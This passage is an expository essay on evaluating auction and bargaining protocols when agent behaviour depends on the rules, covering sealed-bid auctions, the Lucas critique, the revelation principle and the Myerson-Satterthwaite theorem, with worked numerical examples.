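# Evaluating multi-agent protocols when agent behaviour and protocol design depend on each other

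## What is a protocol, and what does it leave to the agents?

A protocol is a set of rules under which several agents bid, bargain, vote or trade. It fixes which actions each agent may take, when, and what outcome follows. The agents may be people, firms, or programs that act on behalf of a person or firm (the client), and each pursues its own ends. Examples of protocols include the bidding rules of an auction house, the rules for electing a committee, and the order of offers and replies through which two programs settle a price. Economists call the same thing a mechanism or a game form. Evaluating a protocol means working out how good its outcomes will be, usually compared with those of another set of rules that could do the same job. Those outcomes depend on how the agents behave, which in turn depends partly on the protocol.

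Binmore and Vulkan (1997), in *Applying Game Theory to Automated Negotiation*, observed that nobody can compare two protocols without specifying how the agents behave, and that nobody can design an optimising agent without some information about the protocol. The first problem falls to the protocol designer, who chooses the rules, and the second to the agent maker, who builds or programs an agent to act under them. Binmore and Vulkan, economists at University College London, met both problems at once because they were working with computer scientists on programs that would negotiate between departments of British Telecom, and the rules and the programs were being developed at the same time. The journal version, in *Netnomics*, is Binmore and Vulkan (1999).

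### Environment, protocol, strategy, outcome

The rules of chess are a simple example of a protocol. They fix how a bishop moves, whose turn it is and what counts as checkmate, but leave the players to decide which opening to use and when to give up a pawn. Somebody who knows only the rules can referee a game, but predicting who will win or how long the game will last also requires knowing the players' strategies. A strategy is an agent's complete plan for acting under a protocol, given what the agent knows, including replies to moves that the opponent may never make.

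Another element, the agents' aims, is easy to overlook in chess because both players want to win and each knows that the other does. In a market, agents have different aims, and often only the agent knows its own. These aims are part of the environment, which is everything the protocol designer has to take as given: the agents, their preferences, their information and the feasible outcomes.

Vernon Smith built his method for laboratory market experiments on this separation. His Nobel lecture in economics, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (Smith, 2002), defines three terms. The environment is the collection of agents' values that define the gains from trade. The institution, which corresponds to the protocol, is the language of messages in a market and the rules for exchanging them and forming contracts. Behaviour is the agents' choice of messages, given the environment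 and the institution.

The scheme goes back to a 1982 article in which Vernon L. Smith described the environment as a list of agents, a list of commodities and the characteristics of each agent. He took the idea from theorists. In the article, reprinted as *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (Smith, 1991), he dates the formal study of information in resource allocation to Leonid Hurwicz's work of 1960. The article's first figure is a version of a diagram by the economists Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, as Healy (2026) notes in his lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*.

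The diagram is a triangle with environments, messages and outcomes at its corners, and a little notation conveys it. Let *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ stand for what each of *n* agents wants and knows. Agent *i*'s strategy *s*ᵢ turns *e*ᵢ into a message *m*ᵢ, such as a bid. The protocol contains an outcome rule *h*, which turns the messages into a result. So

outcome = *h*(*s*₁(*e*₁), …, *s*ₙ(*e*ₙ)).

(If a protocol has several rounds, *m*ᵢ stands for everything that agent *i* sends across them.) The third side of the triangle maps each environment directly to the outcomes the designer would like to see in it. A protocol succeeds when the route through the messages leads to those same outcomes. The designer chooses *h* and the permitted messages, but others supply every strategy *s*. To predict an outcome, the designer therefore needs a behavioural assumption, which is a rule specifying which strategies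 agents will use under each protocol in each environment.

The environment and the rules may together leave agents more than one sensible way to behave, in which case the assumption about their behaviour needs its own justification. Laboratory markets, in which the experimenter sets both the environment and the rules, give some reason to think so. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) retells the first of these experiments. Edward Chamberlin gave his Harvard students cards showing a private cost for each seller or a private value for each buyer, and let them walk about the room and haggle in pairs. In 39 of 46 sessions they made more trades than supply and demand predicted, at widely varying prices. Smith later ran a similar market in which buyers and sellers called their bids and offers aloud to the whole room, and prices came close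 to the predicted level. However, he had changed both the trading rule and the number of "days" over which the same people traded with the same cards, so the comparison shows that arrangements matter a great deal but not how much of the difference was due to the trading rule.

Dutch and first-price sealed-bid auctions are a cleaner example. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In both, a bidder chooses a single price and learns nothing useful before committing to it, so theory treats them as the same game when each bidder's valuation is independent of the others'. Bergstrom reports that the two auctions nevertheless produced different results in laboratory experiments. A designer who predicted behaviour from the formal rules alone would have missed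 that difference.

Economists often call a protocol "the rules of the game". The phrase comes from card and board games, but the idea that rules define what people may do also has other roots in economics. In *Institutional Economics*, Commons (1931) described "working rules", enforced by collective sanctions, that indicate what individuals can, must or may do. By the 1990s "rules of the game" was in ordinary use, and Binmore and Vulkan treat it as a synonym for "mechanism". People can break a working rule and risk the penalty, whereas a program that tries to send a message outside its protocol may get no response. Economists also dispute whether an institution consists of rules or of the behaviour that has become established under them.

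### Equilibrium, dominant strategy and private information

A small example will illustrate the remaining definitions. A buyer needs a job done and invites two firms, Ash and Birch, to submit one sealed bid each. The protocol allows only two bids, 14 and 20. The lower bid wins, the winner receives what it bid, and a fair coin decides a tie. The job would cost Ash 4 and Birch 10. Each firm cares about its average profit. If both bid 14, each has an even chance of winning. Ash would earn 14 − 4 = 10 if it won, so its average profit is 5. Birch would earn 14 − 10 = 4, so its average profit is 2. Average profits for the other pairs of bids are calculated the same way.

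| | Birch bids 14 | Birch bids 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash bids 14** | Ash 5, Birch 2 | Ash 10, Birch 0 |
| **Ash bids 20** | Ash 0, Birch 4 | Ash 8, Birch 5 |

Ash does better by bidding 14 whatever Birch does. If Birch bids 14, Ash gets 5 rather than 0, and if Birch bids 20, Ash gets 10 rather than 8. Bidding 14 is therefore a dominant strategy for Ash, meaning that it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the other agents do. Birch has no dominant strategy, because its best reply is 14 if Ash bids 14 and 20 if Ash bids 20.

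An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Here there is one, in which both firms bid 14. If Ash alone moved to 20, its payoff would fall from 5 to 0, and if Birch alone did so, its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. An equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the agents. Both firms would earn more if both bid 20, but Ash would then gain by undercutting Birch.

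All of this assumes that the two firms can see the table, and normally they cannot. Each firm knows only its own cost, which is private information, meaning something one agent knows and the others do not. If the rival bids 14, a firm with a cost below 14 does better to bid 14 too. If the rival bids 20, a firm with cost *c* earns 14 − *c* by bidding 14 and (20 − *c*)/2 on average by bidding 20, so bidding 14 is better only when *c* is below 8. A firm with a cost below 8 therefore has a dominant strategy, which is to bid 14, while a firm with a cost between 8 and 14 has to guess what its rival will bid. If Ash's cost were also 10, two bids of 20 would form a second equilibrium, and the buyer might pay 20 instead of 14. Birch does not know Ash's cost, so it cannot tell which of these situations it is in. Its strategy has to be a plan of the form "bid 14 if my cost is below some figure, otherwise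 20", which the notation *s*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ) expresses.

A party that knows enough about the other side can capture nearly all the gain from a deal. Binmore and Vulkan consider a seller whose service costs nothing to provide, facing a buyer with a deadline and no alternative supplier. If the seller knew the deadline and the most the buyer would pay, the seller could wait until the last moment and demand nearly all of that sum, and a rational buyer would accept. Experimenters keep such knowledge out of their markets by telling subjects only their own rewards, a practice Smith (1980) describes in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*. This limits envy and generosity between subjects and matches conditions outside the laboratory, where nobody observes another person's utility.

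### The criteria for a good protocol

People want different things from a protocol. *Mechanism design theory*, the Nobel Prize organisation's page on the 2007 economics prize, lists social welfare, profit from market transactions, a fair allocation of resources and a healthy natural environment among the possible goals. Computer scientists also want protocols that need little communication and computation, because networks and small processors have limited capacity. Seven criteria are commonly used, and they differ in what an evaluator must know to apply them.

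| Criterion | Meaning | What the evaluator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | The same rules apply to every agent in the same role | The rules |
| No central decision-maker | The agents reach an outcome without an authority that decides for them | The rules |
| Simplicity | Few messages and little calculation | The rules for the permitted messages; the strategies for the calculation |
| Stability | No agent gains by changing its strategy alone | Rules, environment and strategies |
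| Efficiency | The share of the possible total gain that the agents realise | Rules, environment and strategies |
| Revenue | What the seller takes in or, in purchasing, what the buyer pays | Rules, environment and strategies |
| Fairness | Equal treatment, or an acceptable division of the gains | The rules for equal treatment; all three for the division |

When no total gain is defined, an outcome is efficient in a weaker sense if no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

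In the purchasing example, we can work out some properties from the rules alone. The rules are symmetric, since swapping the names Ash and Birch would not change them, and they call for three messages, two bids and one announcement. Other protocols don't fix the number of messages. In the bargaining protocol that Binmore and Vulkan analyse, two agents make offers and counteroffers until one accepts or walks away, and in principle they could go on forever. The rules limit what an agent may send at each turn, but the total number of messages depends on how stubborn the agents are.

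The rules alone don't determine a protocol's efficiency, because it also depends on the bids. Suppose the buyer values the finished job at 24. The largest possible gain is 24 − 4 = 20, when Ash does the work. If Birch does it, the gain is 14. If Ash bids 14 and Birch bids 20, Ash wins and efficiency is 100%. If they tie at either price, the coin toss gives Birch half the jobs on average, so average efficiency is 85%. If Ash bids 20 and Birch bids 14, Birch wins and efficiency is 70%. The buyer pays 14 or 20, depending on the bids.

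An observer who sees Birch win at 14 also cannot tell whether the firm with the lower costs got the job, because the costs are private. In the laboratory the experimenter can tell, having assigned the costs and values and paid the subjects according to them. Smith's 1980 paper describes this technique of inducing values with money. The technique is a large part of why experiments can report efficiency as a percentage, while field studies can often report only prices and volumes.

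### The two standard exercises

Economists usually take either the rules or the agents' behaviour as given and study the other. Binmore and Vulkan distinguish models that look for the optimal behaviour of individuals or firms under given rules from models that look for the best rules, assuming that agents behave optimally.

The first exercise is for the agent maker, who takes the rules as given. Suppose Birch's client asks for a bid, and let *p* be the probability that Ash bids 14. On average, Birch earns 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) by bidding 14 and 5(1 − *p*) by bidding 20, so the low bid is better whenever *p* exceeds one third. This threshold would change if the buyer altered the permitted bids or the way ties are handled.

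The second exercise is about designing the protocol. The buyer dislikes giving half the jobs to the more expensive firm, and considers a rule under which Ash wins every tie. If the firms play an equilibrium, both still bid 14, Ash does the work, and efficiency rises from 85% to 100% at the same price. However, the rule no longer treats the firms equally, and the buyer has to know beforehand which one is cheaper. The rule also changes the firms' reasoning. Ash no longer has a dominant strategy, because if Birch bids 20, Ash can now bid 20 too and be sure of earning 16. Birch now does have one, since bidding 14 is never worse for it than bidding 20. If Ash doesn't realise this, and thinks the chance that Birch will bid 20 is above five in eight, Ash will bid 20. Birch then takes the job at 14, and efficiency drops to 70%, which is lower than under the old rule.

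Protocol design takes the agents' behaviour as given, while agent design takes the protocol as given. This does little harm when one of them is in fact fixed, as when newcomers learn to bid in an auction whose rules are long settled. Neither was fixed in automated negotiation in 1997, but Binmore and Vulkan still advised keeping the two design tasks separate. They also required that the behaviour a protocol designer assumes be an equilibrium of the chosen protocol, because otherwise somebody can build a new agent that exploits the existing ones and disrupts the system.

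## Why can two protocols not be compared without saying how agents behave?

Binmore and Vulkan assert the dependence of protocols on behaviour in a single sentence. A formula makes the reason plain. Suppose a protocol designer has settled on a criterion, such as revenue, and let *w* be the score that an outcome gets on it. Let *h*ₚ be the outcome rule of protocol *p*. The behavioural assumption *B* supplies a strategy for every agent under every protocol, so that *B*(*p*) = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). The value of *p* under *B* is then

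*V*(*p*, *B*) = E[ *w*( *h*ₚ(*s*₁(*e*₁), …, *s*ₙ(*e*ₙ)), *e* ) ],

where E stands for the average over environments *e*, each weighted by how likely it is. To calculate it, the designer takes an environment, works out what each agent would send, applies the outcome rule to those messages, scores the result, and averages the scores over all environments.

Without *B*, the calculation stops at the second step, because there are no messages for *h*ₚ to turn into outcomes. We can then compare two protocols only if one's worst possible outcome is at least as good as the other's best, which is seldom true of serious alternatives. For example, a seller who gives an item away by lottery earns nothing, so any auction that never pays its bidders earns at least as much, however they bid.

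A designer cannot always describe behaviour once and use the description for every protocol. Sometimes this is because the protocols permit different messages, but the same description can also fail when the permitted messages are identical, as the following example shows.

### Two sealed-bid auctions

A seller offers one item, which is worth nothing to her, to two bidders. Each bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the other's, and only the bidder knows it. The seller can use a first-price or a second-price sealed-bid auction. The only difference is that the winner pays its own bid in the first-price auction and the other bidder's bid in the second-price auction.

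In the second-price auction, a bidder with value *v* who faces another bid *r* gains *v* − *r* if it wins, whatever it bid. Bidding more than *v* changes the result only when *r* lies between *v* and the higher bid, and then the bidder wins but pays more than *v*. Bidding less than *v* changes the result only when *r* lies between the lower bid and *v*, and then the bidder misses an item it could have won for less than *v*. (A coin decides ties, and the same reasoning holds whichever way it falls.) No other bid does better than *v*, so bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. The proof assumes nothing about how the other bidder behaves or what the item is worth to that bidder.

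If both bid their values, the seller receives the lower of the two values. The chance that both values exceed *x* is (1 − *x*)², and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an average revenue of 1/3. The two values add up to 1 on average, so the higher one averages 2/3.

In the first-price auction, a bidder who bids its full value makes no profit even when it wins. To profit, it has to bid less than its value, which auction specialists call shading, and how much less depends on the rival. Suppose each bidder bids a fraction *k* of its value. The bidder with the higher value wins, and average revenue is 2*k*/3. The first-price auction therefore earns more than the second-price auction if *k* is above 1/2, the same if it is 1/2, and less if it is below 1/2.

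Bidding half of one's value is also the equilibrium strategy. If the rival does this, its bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1/2. A bidder with value *v* who bids *b* in that range wins with probability 2*b* and earns 2*b*(*v* − *b*) on average, which is largest when *b* = *v*/2. The two auctions' equal revenue does not depend on these particular numbers. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) states the revenue equivalence theorem, by William Vickrey and Roger Myerson, as giving the two auctions the same expected revenue when bidders' values are independent. The usual version also requires bidders who are alike and who play an equilibrium.

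Suppose the designer assumed that bidders bid the same fraction *k* of their values in both auctions. The second-price auction would earn *k*/3 and the first-price auction 2*k*/3, which is twice as much for every *k*. But no value of *k* is sensible under both rules. If both bidders bid their full values in the first-price auction, neither ever makes a profit, and either could earn *v*²/4 on average by bidding half its value instead. If both bid half their values in the second-price auction, a bidder sometimes loses an item that it could have bought for less than its value. *B* therefore has to be a function of *p*.

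In all these cases the bidder with the higher value wins, and efficiency is 100%. Efficiency falls when the bidders shade by different amounts. If one bids a fraction *k*₁ of its value and the other a smaller fraction *k*₂, the second bidder has the higher value but loses with probability (1 − *t*)/2, where *t* = *k*₂/*k*₁. Efficiency is then 1 − (1 − *t*)²/4, and average revenue is *k*₁(3 + *t*²)/6.

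| Auction | Bids as a share of value | Average revenue | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Both 100% | 0.333 | 100% |
| First-price | Both 100% | 0.667 | 100% |
| First-price | Both 50% | 0.333 | 100% |
| First-price | Both 40% | 0.267 | 100% |
| First-price | 100% and 50% | 0.542 | 93.8% |
| First-price | 75% and 25% | 0.389 | 88.9% |
| First-price | 60% and 30% | 0.325 | 93.8% |

If one bidder in a first-price auction bids 75% of its value and the other bids 25%, they shade by half on average, as in equilibrium, but the seller earns more than in equilibrium and the item goes to the wrong bidder in one auction out of three. If they bid 60% and 30%, the seller earns less than in a second-price auction and the item goes to the wrong bidder more often. The designer therefore needs to know how shading varies between bidders as well as its average.

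### Bids for a telephone call

The same comparison arises in purchasing, where the lowest bid wins. In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture on automated negotiation, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine a telephone that collects a bid from each long-distance carrier whenever its owner dials. MCI would accept as little as 18 cents per minute, AT&T 20 cents and Sprint 23 cents. Under the first rule, the lowest bidder wins the call and receives the price it bid.

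MCI's computer then has a reason to bid more than 18. If it expects no rival to bid below 22, it may bid 21. But if AT&T bids 20, it gets the call, even though MCI could have carried it for two cents less. Rosenschein and Zlotkin add that the bids leave out another cost, because carriers will pay programmers to model their rivals and will try to find out which of a rival's switching stations are down.

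Under the second rule, the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. If MCI bids 1 cent and the next-lowest bid is 10, MCI has to carry the call for 10. If it bids 20 instead of 18, it may lose a call worth having, and it receives no more if it wins. So each carrier bids its lowest acceptable price, MCI wins, and the customer pays 20 cents.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin describe the result as a small premium for the customer, who pays 20 cents rather than 18. But the customer would pay 18 under the first rule only if MCI bid its lowest acceptable price, and they have just explained why it would not. If every carrier added two cents, the bids would be 20, 22 and 25, and the customer would pay 20 under the first rule as well. With a larger markup, the second rule would be cheaper. The second rule costs the customer more only if the carriers add less than two cents, and the example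 does not specify how much they add.

### Behaviour observed under the old rules

Sellers of online advertising made the same mistake. When a web page opens, an exchange auctions its advertising space among programs that bid for advertisers, and for years most exchanges used second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) reports that the move to first-price auctions began with website publishers who saw a large gap between the two highest bids, sometimes as much as 70%, and wanted some of that money. The highest bid is never below the second-highest, so a seller who recalculates last month's revenue under the first-price rule will never find a loss, whatever the bids were. But this calculation keeps the bids fixed, and bidders chose them knowing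 that they would not have to pay them in full.

Goke and colleagues measured how average prices changed after the switch at four dates between 2017 and 2020, comparing publishers that switched with others that had not. In three of the four cases the average price jumped in the first week, by 43%, 25% and 25% on the estimates that best allow for earlier trends. The increase was mostly gone after ten weeks in one of these cases and after fifteen in another. In the case with the largest jump, it was not gone by the time the comparison publishers switched too. The fourth case involved a single publisher and showed no statistically significant jump. If every bidder had moved to its equilibrium bid at once, the average price would have settled immediately at a new level.

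Goke and colleagues interpret this as bidders shading too little at first and then learning to shade more. In the notation of the example, *k* started too high and came down. This is plausible, but the evidence has gaps. In some estimates one group's price rose again after ten weeks for no clear reason, and the data include only advertising space that sold, so they don't show whether more of it went unsold. In three of the four cases, the price rose less for advertisers who used the exchange's own bidding program than for the rest, which suggests that bidders shaded unequally in a way that lowers efficiency. A publisher who evaluated the new rule after one week would have reported a large gain, but in two of the cases a publisher who waited fifteen weeks might have reported almost none.

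Electricity buyers in California hoped to save money by paying each generator its own offer. Under the existing rule, uniform pricing, every generator whose offer was accepted received the same price, set by the most expensive accepted offer. Suppose three generators each offer one unit, at 30, 50 and 90 dollars, and the market needs all three. Buyers pay 270 dollars under uniform pricing, but the same offers would cost 170 if each generator were paid what it offered. Kahn, Cramton and colleagues, in *Pricing in the California Power Exchange Electricity Market*, called the belief that such a switch would bring substantial relief "simply mistaken", because bidding would change radically. The generator that offered 30 dollars did so knowing it would receive more. Under the new rule, it would try to guess the highest acceptable offer and bid just below it. If it guessed too high, it would stand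 idle while a generator that was more expensive to run took its place. This forecast also rests on an assumption about behaviour, but the 170-dollar figure assumes that generators would keep making the same offers when they no longer had a reason to.

The general form of this error comes from macroeconomics. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the practice of estimating a model of the economy from past data and then using it to simulate new policies. The model's parameters, *θ*, summarise how people spend, invest and set prices. People choose these responses based on the policy they expect, so under a policy rule *λ* the parameters are *θ*(*λ*). A simulation that changes *λ* but keeps the old *θ* describes an economy that would not exist. Lucas's *λ* corresponds to the protocol *p*, and *θ*(*λ*) to *B*(*p*).

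Lucas's best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose firms produce more than usual when prices rise faster than they expected. While inflation averages 3%, they expect 3%, and the data show output rising in years when inflation is higher. A government might conclude that it can keep output higher with 5% inflation every year. But once firms expect 5%, it no longer surprises them, and output returns to normal. The estimated relation was accurate as long as the policy stayed the same. Lucas therefore denied that a model's success at forecasting under existing policy is evidence that it can evaluate a new one. How much behaviour shifts in a given case has to be measured, and some Keynesian economists doubted that such shifts explained much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

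Programmers of negotiating agents can make the same error. The agents in the British Telecom project used rules of thumb drawn from human bargaining, and Binmore and Vulkan warned that a programmer may not know the circumstances to which human practice is adapted. A rule that works between people who will meet again may be easy to exploit when used by programs that meet only once.

An experiment that runs both protocols measures the value of each only under agents' behaviour at the time. Toulis and Parkes (2014), in *Long-term causal effects of economic mechanisms on agent incentives*, consider an experimenter who randomly assigns agents to one of two protocols and collects their reports before behaviour has settled. The experimenter wants to know which protocol will have more truthful agents in the long run, but sees only what agents report, not whether it is true. Toulis and Parkes therefore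 use a model of equilibrium behaviour to move the early estimates towards the long-term effect. In their application to kidney exchanges, this did better than methods that ignored strategy. They acknowledge that the approach works only if the equilibrium model describes the agents well, so the experiment reduces the reliance on *B* but does not remove it.

### Is the dependence a vicious circle?

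A protocol's value depends on how agents behave, which in turn depends on the protocol. The designer can avoid circularity by choosing the rules before seeing the agents' strategies. This requires only the function *B*, which gives the agents' response to each set of rules, including rules that nobody has yet adopted.

Suppose the designer announces a protocol and cannot change it afterwards, and the agents then choose their strategies. The designer can work backwards by finding *B*(*p*) and calculating *V*(*p*, *B*) for each candidate *p*, then choosing the protocol with the highest value. There may be too many candidates to try one by one, although for equilibrium behaviour a theorem called the revelation principle narrows the search. Rosenschein and Zlotkin assume this order. In their example, engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony agree on rules for how their electronic assistants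 will schedule appointments, and then each firm programs its own assistant.

For example, the seller in a second-price auction can set a reserve price *R*. She will not sell below *R*, and the winner pays *R* if the other bid is lower. Bidding one's value is still dominant, by the same proof, because the reserve acts like another rival bid. Average revenue is 1/3 + *R*² − 4*R*³/3, which peaks at 5/12 when *R* = 1/2. This is more than the 1/3 she earns without a reserve, although the item now goes unsold one time in four.

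This answer depends on her keeping to the announced reserve. If she can set it after reading the bids, she will put it just under the highest one, and the winner will pay almost exactly what it bid. The auction is then effectively a first-price auction. If bidders don't suspect this, they will bid their values and she will collect 2/3. If they do, they will bid half their values and she will collect 1/3, which is 1/12 less than the 5/12 she would collect if she couldn't change the reserve. Goke and colleagues report that some advertisers believed the exchanges set price floors after the bids had come in, and that the industry saw first-price auctions partly as a remedy.

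Lucas drew a similar conclusion about governments. An outsider has some hope of forecasting from past data how people will respond to a rule change if the government makes it openly and people understand it. When policy changes follow no announced pattern, people discover them gradually, and no outsider can forecast their response. Agents who can predict the designer's choice create a further difficulty, because they may adjust to a new rule before it arrives. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method Lucas developed with Thomas Sargent is itself open to Lucas's critique. Grossman distinguishes what would happen under a policy from what will happen. To forecast what will happen, he treats the policy as somebody's choice, which also has to be explained.

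Committing to a protocol is of little use to a designer who cannot predict how agents will respond. In the advertising study, the rules were fixed, publishers told the bidding firms about the change beforehand, and every bid request stated the auction type. Prices still jumped in a way that equilibrium theory did not predict. A protocol can also have several equilibria. In the example of Ash and Birch, equal costs of 10 gave two equilibria with different prices, so *V* is no longer a single number. Binmore and Vulkan note that when agents bargain with private information, the set of equilibria is usually large, and in some of them agreement takes many rounds. If two protocols have overlapping ranges of possible values, the designer cannot rank them without a reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another.

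When the designer revises the rules in response to the agents and the agents' makers revise the agents in response to the rules, nobody moves first and the designer has no last step to reason back from. The designer can look for a protocol and a set of strategies that are each the best reply to the other, but there may be several such pairs or none. Simply reacting to observed behaviour can leave the designer with a worse protocol. For example, a seller who reviews her auction every month using that month's bids will choose the first-price rule every time, even if the bidders have come to bid less than half their values and the second-price rule would earn her more.

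## What can be concluded if agents are assumed to play an equilibrium?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a goal and looks for rules that would achieve it. Economists in this field supply the missing function *B* by assumption. They choose a solution concept, which is a precise definition of equilibrium, and let *B*(*p*) be the strategies that satisfy it under protocol *p*. They then compare protocols by comparing their equilibria, as the Nobel committee's survey *Mechanism design theory* explains. The advertising publishers' calculation would not have met this standard, because it used the old bids, which were not an equilibrium under the new rule.

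The strictest common solution concept requires every agent to have a dominant strategy. Bayesian equilibrium is weaker. It requires only that each agent's strategy maximize its average payoff over what the other agents might privately know, given the strategies they use. Every agent bidding half its value in the first-price auction was an equilibrium of this kind.

The choice of equilibrium concept affects what a designer can achieve. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bridge. Under a protocol due to Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, people report what the bridge is worth to them, and the town builds it if the reports add up to more than the cost. Each person then pays the cost minus the total of everyone else's reports. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, but the payments generally don't add up to the cost. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget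 by requiring only that truthful reporting be a Bayesian equilibrium, although under their protocol some people would rather stay out once they know their own values.

### The revelation principle

In a direct protocol, an agent's only action is to report its private information. According to the revelation principle, any outcome that some protocol produces in equilibrium is also the outcome of a direct protocol in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium. The designer can therefore limit the search to direct protocols of this kind.

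To prove it, take any protocol with outcome rule *h* and any equilibrium (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) of that protocol. Build a direct protocol that asks each agent *i* for a report *r*ᵢ, works out the message that an agent with that information would have sent in the old equilibrium, and applies the old outcome rule to these messages:

*h*\*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) = *h*(*s*₁(*r*₁), …, *s*ₙ(*r*ₙ)).

If everyone reports truthfully, the outcome is the same as in the old equilibrium. Suppose agent *i* expects the others to be truthful and considers a false report *r*. The direct protocol would then send the message *s*ᵢ(*r*) on its behalf, while the others' messages would be the same as in the old equilibrium. But agent *i* could have sent *s*ᵢ(*r*) under the old protocol too, and this would not have raised its average payoff, because the old strategies were an equilibrium. A false report therefore does not raise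 its average payoff under the direct protocol either, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

In the direct version of a first-price auction with two bidders, for example, the bidders report their values, and the one with the higher report wins and pays half of that report. Against a truthful rival, a bidder with value *v* who reports *r* wins with probability *r* and earns *r*(*v* − *r*/2) on average, which is largest when *r* = *v*. The bidder has no reason to understate *v* because the protocol already halves the report to set the price. Binmore and Vulkan apply the same idea to a client who instructs an agent.

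The principle reduces the search for the best protocol to a search over truthful direct ones, which is often a small calculation. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, each with probability one half. Both can gain from a trade unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. Suppose a mediator asks for the values and sets a price halfway between them. A seller with value $0 earns $10 or $50 by telling the truth, or $30 on average. By claiming a value of $80, the seller gets a price of $90 when the buyer's value is $100 and no trade otherwise, which averages $45, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium.

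The seller with value 0 and the buyer with value 100 are eager to trade, and the other two types are reluctant. To find a better plan, Myerson has two eager traders always trade at 50 and considers plans that treat buyer and seller alike. That leaves two numbers to choose: the probability *q* that an eager trader and a reluctant one make a deal, and the eager trader's profit *y* when they do. An eager trader earns *qy*/2 + 25 on average by being truthful and *q*(100 − *y*)/2 by pretending to be reluctant, so being truthful is optimal only if *q* ≤ 25/(50 − *y*). Reluctant traders will not take part at a loss, so *y* can be at most 20. The largest possible *q* is therefore 5/6, and in one encounter out of twelve the traders still miss a deal that would have benefited both. Replacing the mediator with several rounds of haggling cannot produce a better result in equilibrium.

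The mediator must keep the reports confidential. If a seller with value 0 learned that the buyer's value was 100, the seller would earn about 67 on average by claiming to be reluctant, compared with 50 for telling the truth. The revelation principle also assumes that someone other than the traders sets the rules. Pęski (2024) studies bargainers who both have private information and propose protocols to each other. An offer can then change what the other side believes, and the principle no longer holds.

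### A limit on every bargaining protocol

Because the revelation principle covers all protocols, it can also show that none of them achieves a certain goal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, used it to prove that two traders with private information cannot in general be sure of making every worthwhile trade. Their theorem has the following conditions:

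- One seller owns a single object and faces one buyer.
- The seller's cost of giving up the object and the buyer's value for it are independent, and each trader knows only its own.
- Every cost in some interval is possible, as is every value in another interval, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both traders care only about their average profit.
- Neither takes part if it expects to lose, given what it knows about itself.
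- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no protocol has an equilibrium in which trade occurs whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost and never when it is lower.

The reason is easiest to see when the value *v* and the cost *c* are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A buyer can behave as if its value were slightly lower, say *v* − *d*. It would then trade in the same cases and at the same prices as a buyer with that value, but gain *d* more from each trade. In equilibrium, a buyer's average gain must therefore rise with its value at a rate equal to its probability of trading. If every worthwhile trade takes place, a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v*, so its gain must be at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same argument gives sellers at least 1/6 on average. Together the traders must receive at least 1/3 on average,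 but the trades produce only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

We can also work out how close a protocol can come. Let *p* be 1 when a pair trades and 0 when it does not. Averaged over all values and costs, the same reasoning gives buyers at least E[(1 − *v*)*p*] and sellers at least E[*cp*], both of which must come out of the total gain, E[(*v* − *c*)*p*]. Rearranging shows that *v* − *c* must average at least 1/2 among the pairs that trade. If all worthwhile trades took place, the average would be only 1/3. Giving up the trades with the smallest gains raises the average with the least loss of total gain. If only pairs that differ by at least *t* trade, the average is (1 + 2*t*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *t* = 1/4. The best any protocol can do is therefore to have a pair trade when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4.

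The theorem implies that a government cannot rely on resale to correct an auction that gives an asset to the wrong firm. The firm that values the asset most would have to buy it from the winner, and that bargain may fail because both parties have private information.

The theorem's conclusion may not hold under different conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with probability one half. Trading at a fixed price of 2 whenever both agree captures every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that full efficiency is also possible if the traders dislike risk enough, or if their willingness to trade depends strongly enough on their wealth. The theorem covers only two traders, and double auctions with many buyers and sellers can come much closer to full efficiency.

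### The split-the-difference double auction

In the simplest double auction, the buyer submits a bid and the seller submits an asking price at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this rule in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are spread evenly from 0 to 1, truthful bids would achieve the largest possible average gain from trade, 1/6. But truthful bidding is not an equilibrium, because a seller who asks a little more than its cost gets a better price when it trades.

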